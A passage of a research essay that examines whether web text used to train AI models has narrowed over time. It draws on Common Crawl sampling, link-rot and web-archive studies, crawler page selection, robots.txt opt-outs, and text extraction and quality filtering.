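This matters a good deal for old personal sites. One of the pilot's early essays, which the crawler now seldom revisits, might still be online and yet count as a death. Distinguishing pages that are gone from pages the crawler didn't revisit requires information from outside the series of snapshots. Common Crawl is testing an index that gives, for each host, the number of pages that the crawler has fetched and that are still fresh enough not to fetch again. A researcher can also visit a random sample of the missing addresses.

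### Comparing snapshots from different years

A snapshot can be as large as 100 terabytes compressed, so few researchers can process several whole ones. Each is divided into 100 randomised segments, and Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, tested whether one segment could represent the whole snapshot. He ranked the 100 most common file types in each segment and in the whole snapshot, and compared the rankings. Across four snapshots from 2019 to 2023, the average correlation was about 0.93, and the lowest for any segment was 0.85. He recommends using the most representative segments, and found that a segment's mix of languages was the best guide to identifying them.

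That helps more with studying common features of the web than with studying rare sites, because a segment can give the correct ranking of file types and still miss most small sites. If a snapshot holds a dozen of the pilot's essays and pages are assigned to segments at random, a given segment has an 11% chance of containing any of them.

Thompson also tried to study the web's earlier history using the date on which a server reports that it last changed a page. About 17% of responses include such a date. But for pages fetched on two days in September 2023, 53% of the dates matched the time of the crawl to the second, which suggests that the server had just generated the page. One exact time in April 2005 also appeared on about 365,000 pages in the 2019 snapshot, across more than 31,000 domains. Thompson judged it an error and removed it, though nobody had found the cause. Keeping it would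 have more than doubled the number of pages dated to 2005. Thompson has published the index with these dates added. They can help to date surviving pages, but not pages that vanished before the crawl.

Two snapshots taken a few years apart have little in common. Thompson and Tong cite an estimate that the April 2014 and April 2017 snapshots shared about 7% of their addresses, and Thompson reports an overlap of under 0.4% of pages between 2019 and 2023. A page can be missing from a later snapshot and still be on the web, because each snapshot is a partial selection and the rules for making it change. In 2024, for instance, Common Crawl began updating its map of links every month instead of every quarter, which gave the crawler fresher rankings for choosing pages. In March 2025, it raised the size at which it cuts off long pages from 1 to 5 mebibytes.

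### A procedure for measuring change

To find out whether the web text available for training became less diverse between, say, 2016 and 2026, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the unit and the population. One choice would be hosts, restricted to English-language pages that a classifier labels as personal blogs. The definition, the classifier and the weighting must be the same for both years.

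2. Sample from every snapshot in each year. Thompson and Tong recommend using at least a year of monthly crawls and avoiding those from before 2015. Draw pages at random from many segments, cut long pages to the same maximum length, and check the list of known errors that Common Crawl keeps for each release.

3. Remove duplicates, first by address and then by text, with the same software for both years. Pooling a year's snapshots makes this essential, because otherwise a page that the crawler visits every month counts twelve times. Then read a few hundred pages from hosts that appear only once, to see how many are spam.

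4. Estimate the sample coverage of each year and cut the better-covered sample down to match. Chao and colleagues found that extending the smaller sample also works over short ranges, but that long extrapolations can be unreliable at low orders.

5. Calculate the diversity profile, including orders 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. A clear verdict is possible only if one year's profile lies above the other's throughout.

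6. Estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many artificial samples from a model of the data and recalculating the profile for each. This captures the luck of the draw, but not the effect of a change in the crawler's rules.

The researcher can gauge that last effect by running the same procedure on pairs of neighbouring months. The web's real diversity can hardly change much in four weeks, so large differences between them would mostly come from the crawler. The researcher should treat a ten-year decline as real only if it is much larger than these month-to-month differences. Even then, some of the missing hosts may still be online, so the researcher should check a random sample of them on the live web.

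## What has vanished from the web, and what do archives keep?

Researchers have checked millions of old web addresses this way, and a large share no longer work. When an address stops leading to the page it once held, this is usually called link rot. It could narrow a corpus, which is the second claim in the chain, but only if a page disappears before a crawler copies it. Most studies of link rot instead measure how often a reader who follows an old link reaches a dead end.

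### Three counts of dead pages

The best-known figures come from *When Online Content Disappears*, by Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) at the US-based Pew Research Center. Pew drew about 91,000 random pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023, just under a million in all. When it tried to load them in October and early November 2023, 25% were gone. In 16% of the sample, the page had disappeared but its domain still worked, and in another 9% the whole domain had failed.

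Of the pages captured in 2013, 38% were gone, compared with 8% of those captured earlier in 2023. The share did not fall steadily between those years. Chapekis and colleagues found that 26% of the 2017 pages were gone but 32% of the 2019 pages were, even though the 2017 pages were captured two years earlier. This probably reflects differences in which pages Common Crawl fetched each year. The years refer to when pages were captured, so a page in the 2013 sample may have been online since 1998.

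For *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024) at Old Dominion University and the Internet Archive chose 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine. They aimed for a million first archived in each year up to 2021, but pooled 1996 to 2000 because the archive was small then. When they revisited all the addresses in 2023, only 35.3% still led to a working page.

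Neither study checked whether readers could find the dead pages in an archive. In April 2026, the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* made that check for Pew's data. It covers 5.4 million addresses, including the million general pages and the links Pew had followed from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia.

| | All 5.4 million addresses | General pages only |
|---|---|---|
| Online, with a copy in the Wayback Machine | 56% | 73% online in total |
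| Online, with no copy there | 18% | |
| Dead, with a copy there | 16% | 13% |
| Dead, with no copy there | 10% | 14% |

The Internet Archive reports that only one address in ten has vanished overall, meaning that it is dead and has no copy in the Wayback Machine. But that figure includes links from news sites and Wikipedia, which mostly lead to well-known sites. The share is about 14% among general pages. It rises to nearly a quarter among general pages from 2013, because the Wayback Machine had copies of only 38% of the dead pages from that year.

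Even these figures somewhat overstate the Wayback Machine's own coverage. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive has loaded recent Common Crawl data into the Wayback Machine. Nearly every dead page from the last three years of the sample therefore has a copy there, whether or not the Archive would have captured it by itself.

### Why the death rates differ

Garg and colleagues found 65% of their addresses dead, and Pew's researchers found 25%. Garg's sample goes back much further, but age explains little of the gap. Of the addresses in that sample that the Wayback Machine first captured between 2012 and 2021, 60% were dead, compared with an average of 30% in Pew's figures for 2013 to 2021.

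A better explanation is how each team chose its pages. Garg and colleagues selected addresses by the year they entered the archive, when many would have been fairly new. Pew's researchers selected from whatever Common Crawl fetched that year, including pages that had already lasted a decade. If a site publishes two pages a month, one that stays up for a month and one that stays up for 20 years, half of its new pages are short-lived. But after 20 years it has 240 long-lived pages online and only one short-lived page, so a crawler that picks pages at random will rarely pick the short-lived one.

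The Wayback Machine had no successful capture for 11% of the Old Dominion addresses, so some of them may never have worked. Even if all of that 11% were dead in 2023, leaving them out would lower the share of dead addresses only from 65% to 60%.

The teams also defined dead pages differently. Pew's researchers counted a page as dead only if its domain had failed or the server returned one of nine error codes, such as 404 (not found) and 410 (gone). They counted everything else as live, including most slow servers and sites that block automated visitors. Garg and colleagues counted an address as dead if requesting it didn't end in a successful response.

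The Internet Archive also counts an address as dead after any error, which seems to affect the figures for links most. Pew found that 5% of the links on news pages, 6% of those on government pages and 11% of Wikipedia's references were dead, or at most about 0.8 million links in total. The Archive's totals imply about 1.1 million dead links in the same three groups, even though it counted each address only once.

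Redirects also make it harder to tell which pages survive. On the Old Dominion team's first visit, in June 2023, 15% of the addresses worked directly, 45% were dead and 40% redirected. When the team followed the redirects, about half ended at a working page, which raised the live share to 35%. Most redirects were trivial, such as a switch from "http" to "https", but 3.5 million led somewhere else altogether, such as a login page or a discount pharmacy. Counting all 3.5 million as dead would lower the live share by up to 13 percentage points.

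If the ferry pilot's hosting company redirected every visitor to its own front page, both studies could count all forty of his essays as live, though nobody could read them. Both may also count soft 404s, which are error pages that a server labels as successful. These mistakes would make the studies underestimate how much has been lost. Other mistakes would make them overestimate it. If the pilot moved his essays to Blogger without setting up redirects, the forty old addresses would stop working, but no writing would be lost.

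### How long does a page last?

Garg and colleagues also estimated a median lifespan of 2.3 years for pages overall, 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for deeper pages. This difference matters for a study of voices because essays are nearly always deeper pages. In an older study cited by Holzmann and colleagues, Koehler followed 360 pages for more than four years and similarly found that navigation pages survived better than content pages.

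However, Garg and colleagues calculated these lifespans only from the 7.4 million dead pages that they could date. This makes recent pages look short-lived, because a page first captured in 2019 and dead by 2023 can't have lasted much longer than four years, while pages from 2019 that will last twenty years are still online and aren't counted. The last column illustrates how strong this effect is. It gives the medians that someone would calculate in 2023 from dead pages alone if pages had always died at the same steady rate, with half of them gone after ten years.

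| First captured | Share dead by 2023 | Median lifespan of the dead pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 82% | 7.7 years |
| 2008 | 65% | 5.6 years |
| 2019 | 24% | 1.9 years |

The true median is ten years in every row. The apparent collapse comes entirely from leaving out the survivors.

A poster by Garg and colleagues reports shorter half-lives for newer web addresses: 15 to 20 years for those from the 1990s, six to seven years for the early 2000s, and between six months and three years for 2003 to 2021. Some of this decline would appear even if the web had not become more fragile, because a recent page that has already died must have had a short life. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to include patients who were still alive at their last check-up. Garg and colleagues used this estimator but applied it only to dead pages, so their half-lives leave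 out the pages that survived.

The makeup of the sample also changed. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) had too few early addresses for *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, so they added home pages first captured in 2002 or earlier. Home pages last longer by their measure, and the very short half-lives begin in 2003, just after the additions stop.

Comparing the shares of pages that still work is safer than comparing the lifespans of dead pages. About 40% of the addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021 still worked in 2023, for both home pages and deeper pages. If the addresses were spread evenly over those years and stopped working at a steady rate, half would be gone after four or five years. Among dead pages alone, the median lifespan is 2.6 years for recent home pages and one year for recent deeper pages. Recent home pages may therefore have much less of an advantage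 than the lifespans suggest, although counting deeper pages that redirect to a home page as working artificially narrows the gap.

The date of each page's death is also uncertain. The team's blog post dates it to the first failed visit after the last successful one, which may be years too late, while the poster dates it to the day after the last successful visit, which may be years too early. By the poster's definition, a page that the Wayback Machine stopped visiting in 2010 died in 2010, even if it stayed online until 2022. The two accounts give the same medians, so one of the descriptions must be wrong. If the poster's description is correct, part of the contrast between 8.8 and 1.3 years comes from how long the crawler kept returning, which averaged 14 years for home pages and three for deeper pages.

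### Lost to readers, kept for training

Every page in Pew's general sample came from a Common Crawl snapshot. Readers can no longer open the dead pages, but the text is still in the snapshot, where any developer can use it, even for pages that the Internet Archive counts as vanished. Pew's 38% therefore measures a loss to readers and is not evidence of a loss to a corpus built from old snapshots.

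Whether a corpus contains the dead pages depends on which snapshots its developers used. Earlier corpora tended to use few. According to *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), C4 consists of text from 2019. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt to recreate the training data of Meta's LLaMA model using five snapshots from 2019 to 2023. LLaMA used five from 2017 to 2020.

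Many later projects go back much further. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) reports using 60 snapshots from 2014 to 2023, and *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports using 99 from 2013 to 2024. *Olmo 3* uses 104 snapshots from almost the same period. HPLT 3.0, a multilingual European corpus, combines data from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. It covers 2012 to 2024, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026).

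Suppose the pilot let his domain lapse in 2016. The crawls behind C4, RedPajama and LLaMA came too late to collect anything from it. The other four projects could have his essays if a crawler fetched them before then. A developer who relied entirely on a new crawl could collect only pages that a reader can still open. At least 38% of the pages that Common Crawl had found in 2013 were unavailable to anyone who started crawling in late 2023.

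People sometimes take pages down because they have changed their minds or regret what they wrote, but old snapshots preserve the opinions they have abandoned. Keeping these pages makes a corpus more diverse, though the people who wrote them might not want them kept.

Other sources are less complete. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text that includes wikis volunteers copied and uploaded to the Internet Archive. A model can therefore be trained on a wiki that has since closed. But when a wiki has several copies, the developers use only the most recent, so pages that the wiki's editors deleted before that copy was made are missing.

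A training set can also hold material that readers can't find in the Wayback Machine. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) searched the Wayback Machine for a million image addresses from a large training pool and found only 22.7% of them. The Wayback Machine may save images less thoroughly than essays, but the result is a reason not to use it to test what a corpus contains.

### What disappears before anyone copies it?

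These studies can't count the pages that disappeared before any crawler captured them, which are the pages that matter most for this question. Pew's general sample contains only pages that Common Crawl captured, and the Old Dominion sample contains only addresses in the Wayback Machine's index. The Internet Archive acknowledges this limitation in the second study, where all the dead addresses count as rescued because the sample came from the Archive's own collection.

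To measure this kind of loss, a researcher has to start with addresses from another source, such as links on social media or in newspapers. *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam and Graham, 2025) cites a study that found 10% of the material people shared on social media during the 2011 Egyptian revolution was gone a year later. The Internet Archive collected 88,000 links to outside sites from *New York Times* articles published in 2013. About 40% were dead, but only 2% were both dead and missing from the Wayback Machine.

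The 2% is probably far too low for the web in general, because the Archive took the links from articles it had already saved, and its crawler follows links from the pages it saves. Sites that the *New York Times* links to are also far from obscure, whereas the pilot's only link comes from a local history society.

Pages that exist only briefly are the most likely to escape. Pew's study of Twitter gives some idea of how fast this can happen. The researchers collected 4.8 million tweets as people posted them in March and April 2023 and checked daily until mid-June whether each was still public. By then 18% had disappeared. About 3% went within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month, and half of the tweets that disappeared did so within six days. A monthly crawler would come too late for many of them. (About 6% of all the tweets disappeared and later came back, usually for good.)

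Even when an archive has captured a page, the text may be missing. Garg and colleagues point out that Twitter loads posts separately from the page that contains them, so an archived copy may include the page but not the posts. The same problem affects any site built this way, and it can make a URL appear preserved even though its text is missing.

### Archives lose things too

Links to archived pages can also break. In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) repeatedly loaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives between November 2017 and January 2019. In that time, four of the archives moved to new addresses without automatic redirects, so the researchers had to find the new locations manually.

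Those four archives had supplied 1,981 of the pages, and 537 of these were changed or lost in the move. For 517, the new archive had a version with a different capture time, address or status, though many of these changes were minor, such as a copy made ten minutes later. The researchers could find no version of the other 20, so the permanent loss was about 1%. But Library and Archives Canada then took its whole web archive offline in April 2020, and it was still unavailable when the researchers wrote their paper. A spam site had also taken over the former address of another archive.

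The bigger risk is that web archiving depends so heavily on one organisation. The Web Science and Digital Libraries group's *Comparing the Archival Rate of Arabic and English News Stories* (2025) looked for 2,684 Arabic news stories in 18 public archives. The Internet Archive had copies of 1,435. The other archives together had six, all of which the Internet Archive also had. In October 2024, an attack on the Internet Archive's servers took it partly or wholly offline for a time.

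The HHI for public archiving of these stories is near its maximum. Common Crawl is only a partial backup because it has copies of only some pages.

### Closed hosts and small sites

Some of the largest losses came from single decisions by a company. In 2009 Yahoo closed GeoCities, which had given millions of people free space for home pages. Ten years later it deleted the message archives of Yahoo Groups, where people had discussed topics from rare diseases to model trains. Many of the people who wrote on these services had never had their own domain.

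Ordinary link-rot figures don't show such closures. If a company shuts its hosting service but keeps the domain for something else, Pew's method counts the lost pages among the 16% that disappeared individually rather than the 9% on failed domains. If the company redirects the old addresses to a farewell notice, the pages don't count as dead. Neither Pew nor the Old Dominion team reports how many of its dead pages came from closed services.

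The Wayback Machine appears to have kept many pages from some online services. In an early version of the Old Dominion sample, which had 92 million pages, the 20 domains with the most pages included hyves.nl, a Dutch social network that closed in 2013, with about 125,000 pages, and Twitpic, a photo-sharing service, with about 160,000. Garg and colleagues built this sample from every 6,000th entry in the Archive's index, so the Archive's full holdings must be many times larger. But these counts can't show what fraction of each service the Archive saved, or whether it mostly saved the popular profiles.

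The final sample is less informative about small sites than its size suggests. About 70% of the domains in each year's data had only one address. Garg and colleagues discarded 90% of these domains for most years, reasoning that few people visited them and that many might be by-products of crawling. That is sensible for a study of the web as most people experience it, but anyone studying unusual voices would want to keep these domains, or at least read a few hundred to see what they were.

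At the other extreme, they cut Blogspot from about 521,000 addresses to 463. Their 35% survival rate is therefore weak evidence about the survival of lone pages on obscure domains and blogs on large platforms, which together probably account for most of the web's individual authors.

Small sites may be more likely to disappear. By 2023, 36% of the domains in the sample no longer existed, but they accounted for only 22% of the addresses, so failed domains had fewer sampled addresses on average than surviving ones. This is weak evidence because the team had deliberately changed how many addresses each domain contributed.

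Pew's data on news sites don't show whether small sites survived, only whether the sites' links to other places still worked. Pew found a broken link on 26% of pages from the least visited fifth of news sites and 25% of pages from the most visited fifth.

### Countries and languages

The Wayback Machine's coverage already differed by country in early 2003. For *A Fair History of the Web?*, Thelwall and Vaughan generated random short domain names and checked whether the Internet Archive had at least one page from each of the 521 commercial sites they found. It had pages from 92% of the American sites, 72% of the Taiwanese, 70% of the Singaporean and 58% of the Chinese.

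Language doesn't seem to explain this, because Taiwan's sites, which were in Chinese, did as well as Singapore's, which were in English. Links explain more, since the Archive had 91% of the sites that at least one other site linked to but only 46% of those with no known links. Thelwall and Vaughan also thought site age could be a cause, but age and links are hard to separate because older sites have had more time to collect both links and captures.

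These figures are more than twenty years old and predate most of today's Chinese web. Thelwall and Vaughan also excluded personal sites from their sample, so their study measured how well the Archive covered companies. Personal sites are quite different from commercial ones, though the crawler would have had the same difficulty finding either kind if no other site linked to it.

In *Comparing the Archival Rate of Arabic, English, Danish, and Korean*, Alkwai, Nelson and Weigle (2019) used much larger samples. They started with sites listed in web directories, followed links two steps out, and checked whether each page they collected was in the public archives.

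| Language | Pages | Share with an archived copy | Share for pages listed in the directory DMOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 146,526 | 73% | 93% |
| Arabic | 300,646 | 54% | 96% |
| Korean | 9,482 | 42% | 90% |
| Danish | 105,350 | 40% | 97% |

The differences between languages nearly disappear among pages listed in DMOZ, a large directory that volunteers ran until 2017. This suggests that, as in the 2003 data, archiving depends mainly on whether a crawler can easily find a page. Directories mostly list home pages, which archives favour anyway, so being listed may explain only part of this effect. The Danish figure is misleading because Denmark's national archive preserves Danish sites but is closed to the public, so neither ordinary readers nor crawlers can reach its copies.

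All of these pages were online when the researchers found them, so the table shows how much was at risk, not how much had disappeared. If an Arabic page went offline before any public archive had saved it, those archives would never have its text, though Common Crawl might still have a copy.

The gap in archive coverage between Arabic and English seems to have narrowed. In the 2025 study of news stories, the archives had 53% of the Arabic stories and 58% of the English ones. For stories published up to 2013, the figures were 24% and 47%. But the stories came from only four sites, all run by Arab media companies, and every English story after 2013 came from Al Jazeera. Large news organisations are also the publishers that crawlers are least likely to miss.

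The Internet Archive has acknowledged the imbalance. In *The Whole Earth Web Archive* (2019), it presented a searchable collection of sites from 50 small nations and promised to work further on collecting sites from underrepresented countries. The imbalance would matter little for an English-only corpus, but a multilingual corpus that draws on the Internet Archive, as HPLT does, could have the same bias.

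The largest differences between languages are in Pew's Twitter data. Within about three months, 49% of Turkish tweets and 42% of Arabic tweets had disappeared from public view, compared with 20% of English, 11% of Spanish and 7% of Thai tweets. Chapekis and colleagues don't explain why. Their observation period included Turkey's May 2023 general election, so it may have been an unusual time for Turkish accounts.

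For about 60% of the tweets that disappeared, the whole account had gone private, been deleted or been suspended. Accounts that still had the default profile picture lost more than half of their tweets. Many automated accounts never change the picture, so much of what disappeared may have been spam. But someone who expects trouble for an opinion also has good reason to post it from a new account without a photograph and delete the account later. Without the text of the tweets, we can't tell how many were spam and how many were opinions of this kind.

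### Addresses are not viewpoints

Most of these studies count addresses, and none measures perspectives. If 38% of pages disappear at random, a viewpoint that appears on ten thousand pages loses about 3,800 of them and remains easy to find, while a viewpoint that appears on only one page has a 38% chance of disappearing completely. Random loss is therefore enough to reduce the number of rare viewpoints, even though their expected share of the surviving pages stays the same.

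Pages are unlikely to disappear at random, but it is hard to guess which kinds disappear more often. A personal site may disappear when its owner dies or loses interest. But a company may delete thousands of old product pages when it redesigns its online shop, and each one counts as much as a lost essay. The pilot's essays might well be safer than the average page, since they aren't on a company site that gets redesigned.

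Researchers could use Pew's sample to find out, because Common Crawl still has the text of both the dead and the live pages. For 2013 alone, the sample includes about 35,000 dead pages and 56,000 live ones. Researchers could retrieve both groups, sort them by format, and check whether personal blogs had disappeared more often than shop pages. They could then compare the opinions in dead and live blogs on a few questions, after removing texts that had moved to a new address. If the dead blogs contained positions missing from the live ones, readers would have lost access to material that a developer with the 2013 snapshot still has.

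## Which voices do crawlers, opt-outs and filters leave out?

Many pages that never went offline are missing from training data too. A crawler may skip them, their site may block crawlers, software may mangle their text, or a filter may discard it. These losses are all relevant to the second claim in the chain, that the corpus narrows, but they differ greatly in size and in whom they affect.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

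Common Crawl keeps a database of known web addresses, which held 25 billion in August 2023, and fetches only about a tenth of them in a typical crawl. It used to rely on lists of addresses that other companies donated. Baack explains that since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked domains almost entirely by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when fewer links separate a domain from the rest of the web.

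To score a domain x, take every other domain y, count the links on the shortest route from y to x, and add up the reciprocals of those counts:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

A domain that links directly to x adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no route to x adds nothing.

The only link to the ferry pilot's site comes from the local history society, so every route to his site runs through the society's. If most of the web can reach the society in four links, it can reach him in five, and his score is about four-fifths of the society's. A single link from a well-connected site can therefore raise a score greatly, while a site with no inbound links scores zero. Common Crawl told Baack that the measure is also less vulnerable to spam than the alternatives. If a thousand spam domains link to one another, each gains only about a thousand points, whereas a site that 30 million domains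 can reach in five links scores 6 million.

Every page inherits its domain's score. Common Crawl then adjusts the scores to favour pages that are new or that it hasn't visited recently, and fetches the highest-scoring pages until it fills the month's quota. It sets no fixed minimum score, and it includes only some articles even from Wikipedia.

Common Crawl chooses the size of its quota. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk. That is probably true, but most poorly linked personal sites are also in the lower ranks.

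Baack also found that most of the text is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to show it their English version. Baack argues that automated discovery makes communities with little online presence less likely to be included. This follows from how the score works, but the study didn't measure it.

For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry's public list of all .sk names. Of the 7,787 that responded, only 2,010 appeared in Common Crawl's crawls from July to September 2026, so 74% were missing. Only 2.75% of the missing sites had instructions that blocked Common Crawl's crawler, although others may have blocked it in ways that Lawenda couldn't detect.

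The 74% figure suggests that most sites missing from a recent crawl are missing because the crawler never chose them or never found them. It is not a count of lost voices, because some of the missing domains must be placeholders or second addresses for the same site, and others may appear in older snapshots.

### Text behind a login

A crawler has no account, so it can't read posts that a social network shows only to members. It can't find most chat groups either, because no public page links to the messages. Facebook's instructions to crawlers also exclude Common Crawl, and Baack notes that they did so long before the current disputes over AI.

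It is hard to say how much writing login requirements exclude. Xavier counted visits to sites that require a login, but many of those visits may be to inboxes and bank accounts, which nobody expects to find in a corpus.

The exclusion counts as a loss only if people would otherwise have talked where crawlers could reach them. Later crawls lost the arguments of the pilot's friends if they moved from a public forum to a WhatsApp group, but not if they used to argue in a pub. The exclusion also probably affects some opinions more than others. People who could lose a job over their views have good reason to share them only with people they trust, so public text may make some unpopular views look rarer than they are.

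A company that owns a platform doesn't need a crawler to read it. It could train its own models on posts that nobody else can collect, and outsiders couldn't check how varied those posts were.

### Which sites opt out?

A site's owner can use robots.txt, a text file at the top level of the site, to ask crawlers to stay away. The file names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that it shouldn't fetch. Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot, and OpenAI's main one is called GPTBot. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file.

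Blocks on GPTBot began to spread after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would respect these files. The table combines Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures for sites that fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025 with Lawenda's figures for sites that had any opt-out from AI training in October 2026.

| Sites | Study | Share opting out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most visited | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 25.2% |
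| 100,000 most visited | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 13.4% |
| 1 million most visited | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 10.6% |
| Shopping sites in that million | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 4.0% |
| News outlets with high ratings for accuracy | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 55.4% |
| News outlets with low ratings for accuracy | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 3.7% |
| Random Slovak domains | Lawenda | 4.3% |
| German domains that Common Crawl had recorded | Lawenda | 0.7% |

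In the five countries that Lawenda studied, sites on a list of the world's most popular domains were 4 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites. Even technically skilled owners of small sites often write no rules specifically for AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 569 startup companies' websites and found that 82% named no AI crawler in robots.txt.

Owners of small sites often don't choose whether to opt out of AI training. Shoptet, a Czech service for building online shops, asks developers by default not to train on its shops' pages. That default produced 78% of the opt-outs Lawenda found on Czech sites and 70% of those on Slovak sites. On platforms where an opt-out was on by default, 60% to 95% of sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. If the pilot had built his site with Squarespace, which leaves the setting off by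 default, his essays would almost certainly be open to AI crawlers, whatever he thought about AI training.

Opting out doesn't always keep a page out of Common Crawl. By default, Shoptet only asks developers not to train on the text, so CCBot can still fetch it. Each developer then decides whether to include the text in a corpus.

### Do opt-outs remove dominant publishers or rare voices?

Opt-outs mostly remove dominant publishers. Lawenda cites a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most text in three training corpora, but on only 3.4% of randomly chosen domains. When a large publisher opts out, each remaining source makes up a larger share of the text.

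Platforms are the main exception. Medium, which hosts essays by many independent writers, announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers. That opt-out covers everyone who writes there, including anyone with opinions like the pilot's.

Opt-outs also vary with politics. Using a media-rating site's classifications, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of neutral news outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Among 15,200 domains of all kinds that American voters had shared on Twitter, 18.5% of those shared by both parties' voters blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those shared mostly by one party's voters. In September 2022, before the dispute over AI training, the two groups of domains had blocked CCBot at about the same rate.

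Respecting these choices should therefore make a corpus more partisan, but it won't necessarily add unusual voices. Partisan domains already supplied 27.7% of the text in the 2020 part of FineWeb, a large English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, so they are not rare. It is also unclear how far the corpus has shifted. In one comparison, the partisan share rose by about 12% between 2020 and 2025, but elsewhere in the same paper the increase is 44% for right-wing domains and 55% for left-wing ones. The researchers don't attribute the rise to blocking.

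The opinion that AI companies shouldn't train on people's writing probably loses more text to opt-outs than most opinions do, because the people who hold it most strongly have the most reason to opt out.

Some publishers now block the Internet Archive as well, for fear that AI companies will take their articles from its copies. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, names *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and Reddit among those limiting or blocking access. By June, some 340 local news outlets were also blocking the Archive, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

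Blocking the Internet Archive could do more lasting harm than blocking GPTBot. People can still read an article that AI crawlers can't collect. If the newspaper also blocks the Archive and later closes, there may be no public copy. Local papers print letters, obituaries and reports of planning disputes, and a man who objects to dams may appear in all three.

### Training without the sites that opted out

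Common Crawl checks robots.txt when it fetches a page, so its old snapshots still contain pages from sites that have since opted out. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect of removing such pages. They deleted all documents from sites that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, which removed 8% of the tokens.

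They then trained small models on 100 billion tokens from each version. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. The third version also excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the model trained on it averaged 42.6%. The clearest loss was in medicine. When the researchers added the opted-out medical sites back late in a longer training run, the score on a biomedical test rose from 61.4% to 63.0%.

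Removing the opted-out sites reduced the share of news and science in the corpus and increased the share of personal blogs. If 8% of the text is removed, each remaining site's share rises by about 9%, so the pilot's share would grow slightly. Some text from the large publishers also remained. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* page. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, often because other sites had republished the articles. Nobody republishes the pilot's writing, so none of it would remain if his host opted out.

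The experiment shows that a developer can honour opt-outs without making a small model noticeably less knowledgeable, but none of the tests measured the range of outlooks a model expresses. The loss of text may also have grown. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled older FineWeb-Edu text from the million most visited sites and found that over 20% of it came from domains that blocked CCBot from those pages by August 2025. Their figure is higher than 8% partly because they looked only at popular sites.

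### What gets lost when software extracts the text

A captured page is a file of HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. Developers use a program called an extractor to pull out the main text and drop the menus and advertisements. Most open corpora rely on a single extractor, and the choice of extractor affects which pages remain in the corpus.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three popular text extractors on the same crawl data, then applied the filters and deduplication of DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, to each set of results. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. The filters judge the extracted text, so the same page may pass with one extractor and fail with another that leaves in the menu or cuts half the paragraphs.

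The researchers then combined the surviving pages from all three and trained models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), each on 276 billion tokens. The percentages in the first column show how much each filter kept, ranked by quality score.

| Training data | Tokens available | Broad set of language tasks | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extractor, top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
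| One extractor, top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Three extractors, top 11% from each | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Three extractors, top 11% from one and top 15% from two | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The last row gives the paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 71% in tokens. Part of that gain comes from the looser filter, and with the same filter for all three, the gain is 46%. Combining extractors also lets some near-copies back in, and removing them reduces the 71% to 58%.

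The extractors have different weaknesses. For example, jusText favors full sentences and generally deletes tables, so it would probably lose the pilot's timetables but keep his essays. The losses can also affect whole sites. Among domains with at least 50 surviving pages, more than a quarter got at least 60% of those pages from a single extractor. A writer may therefore be missing from a corpus because of how his site's HTML is arranged, regardless of his opinions.

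### Whose pages do quality filters remove?

To select for quality, the developers of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages recommended on Reddit from ordinary crawled pages, then favoured pages that resembled the first group. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues applied a replica of this filter to high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to those from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, as Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues recount in *AboutMe* (2024).

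In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found problems with the word filter used to build C4, which deleted every page containing any word on a list aimed mainly at pornography. Baack notes that the filter also removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities.

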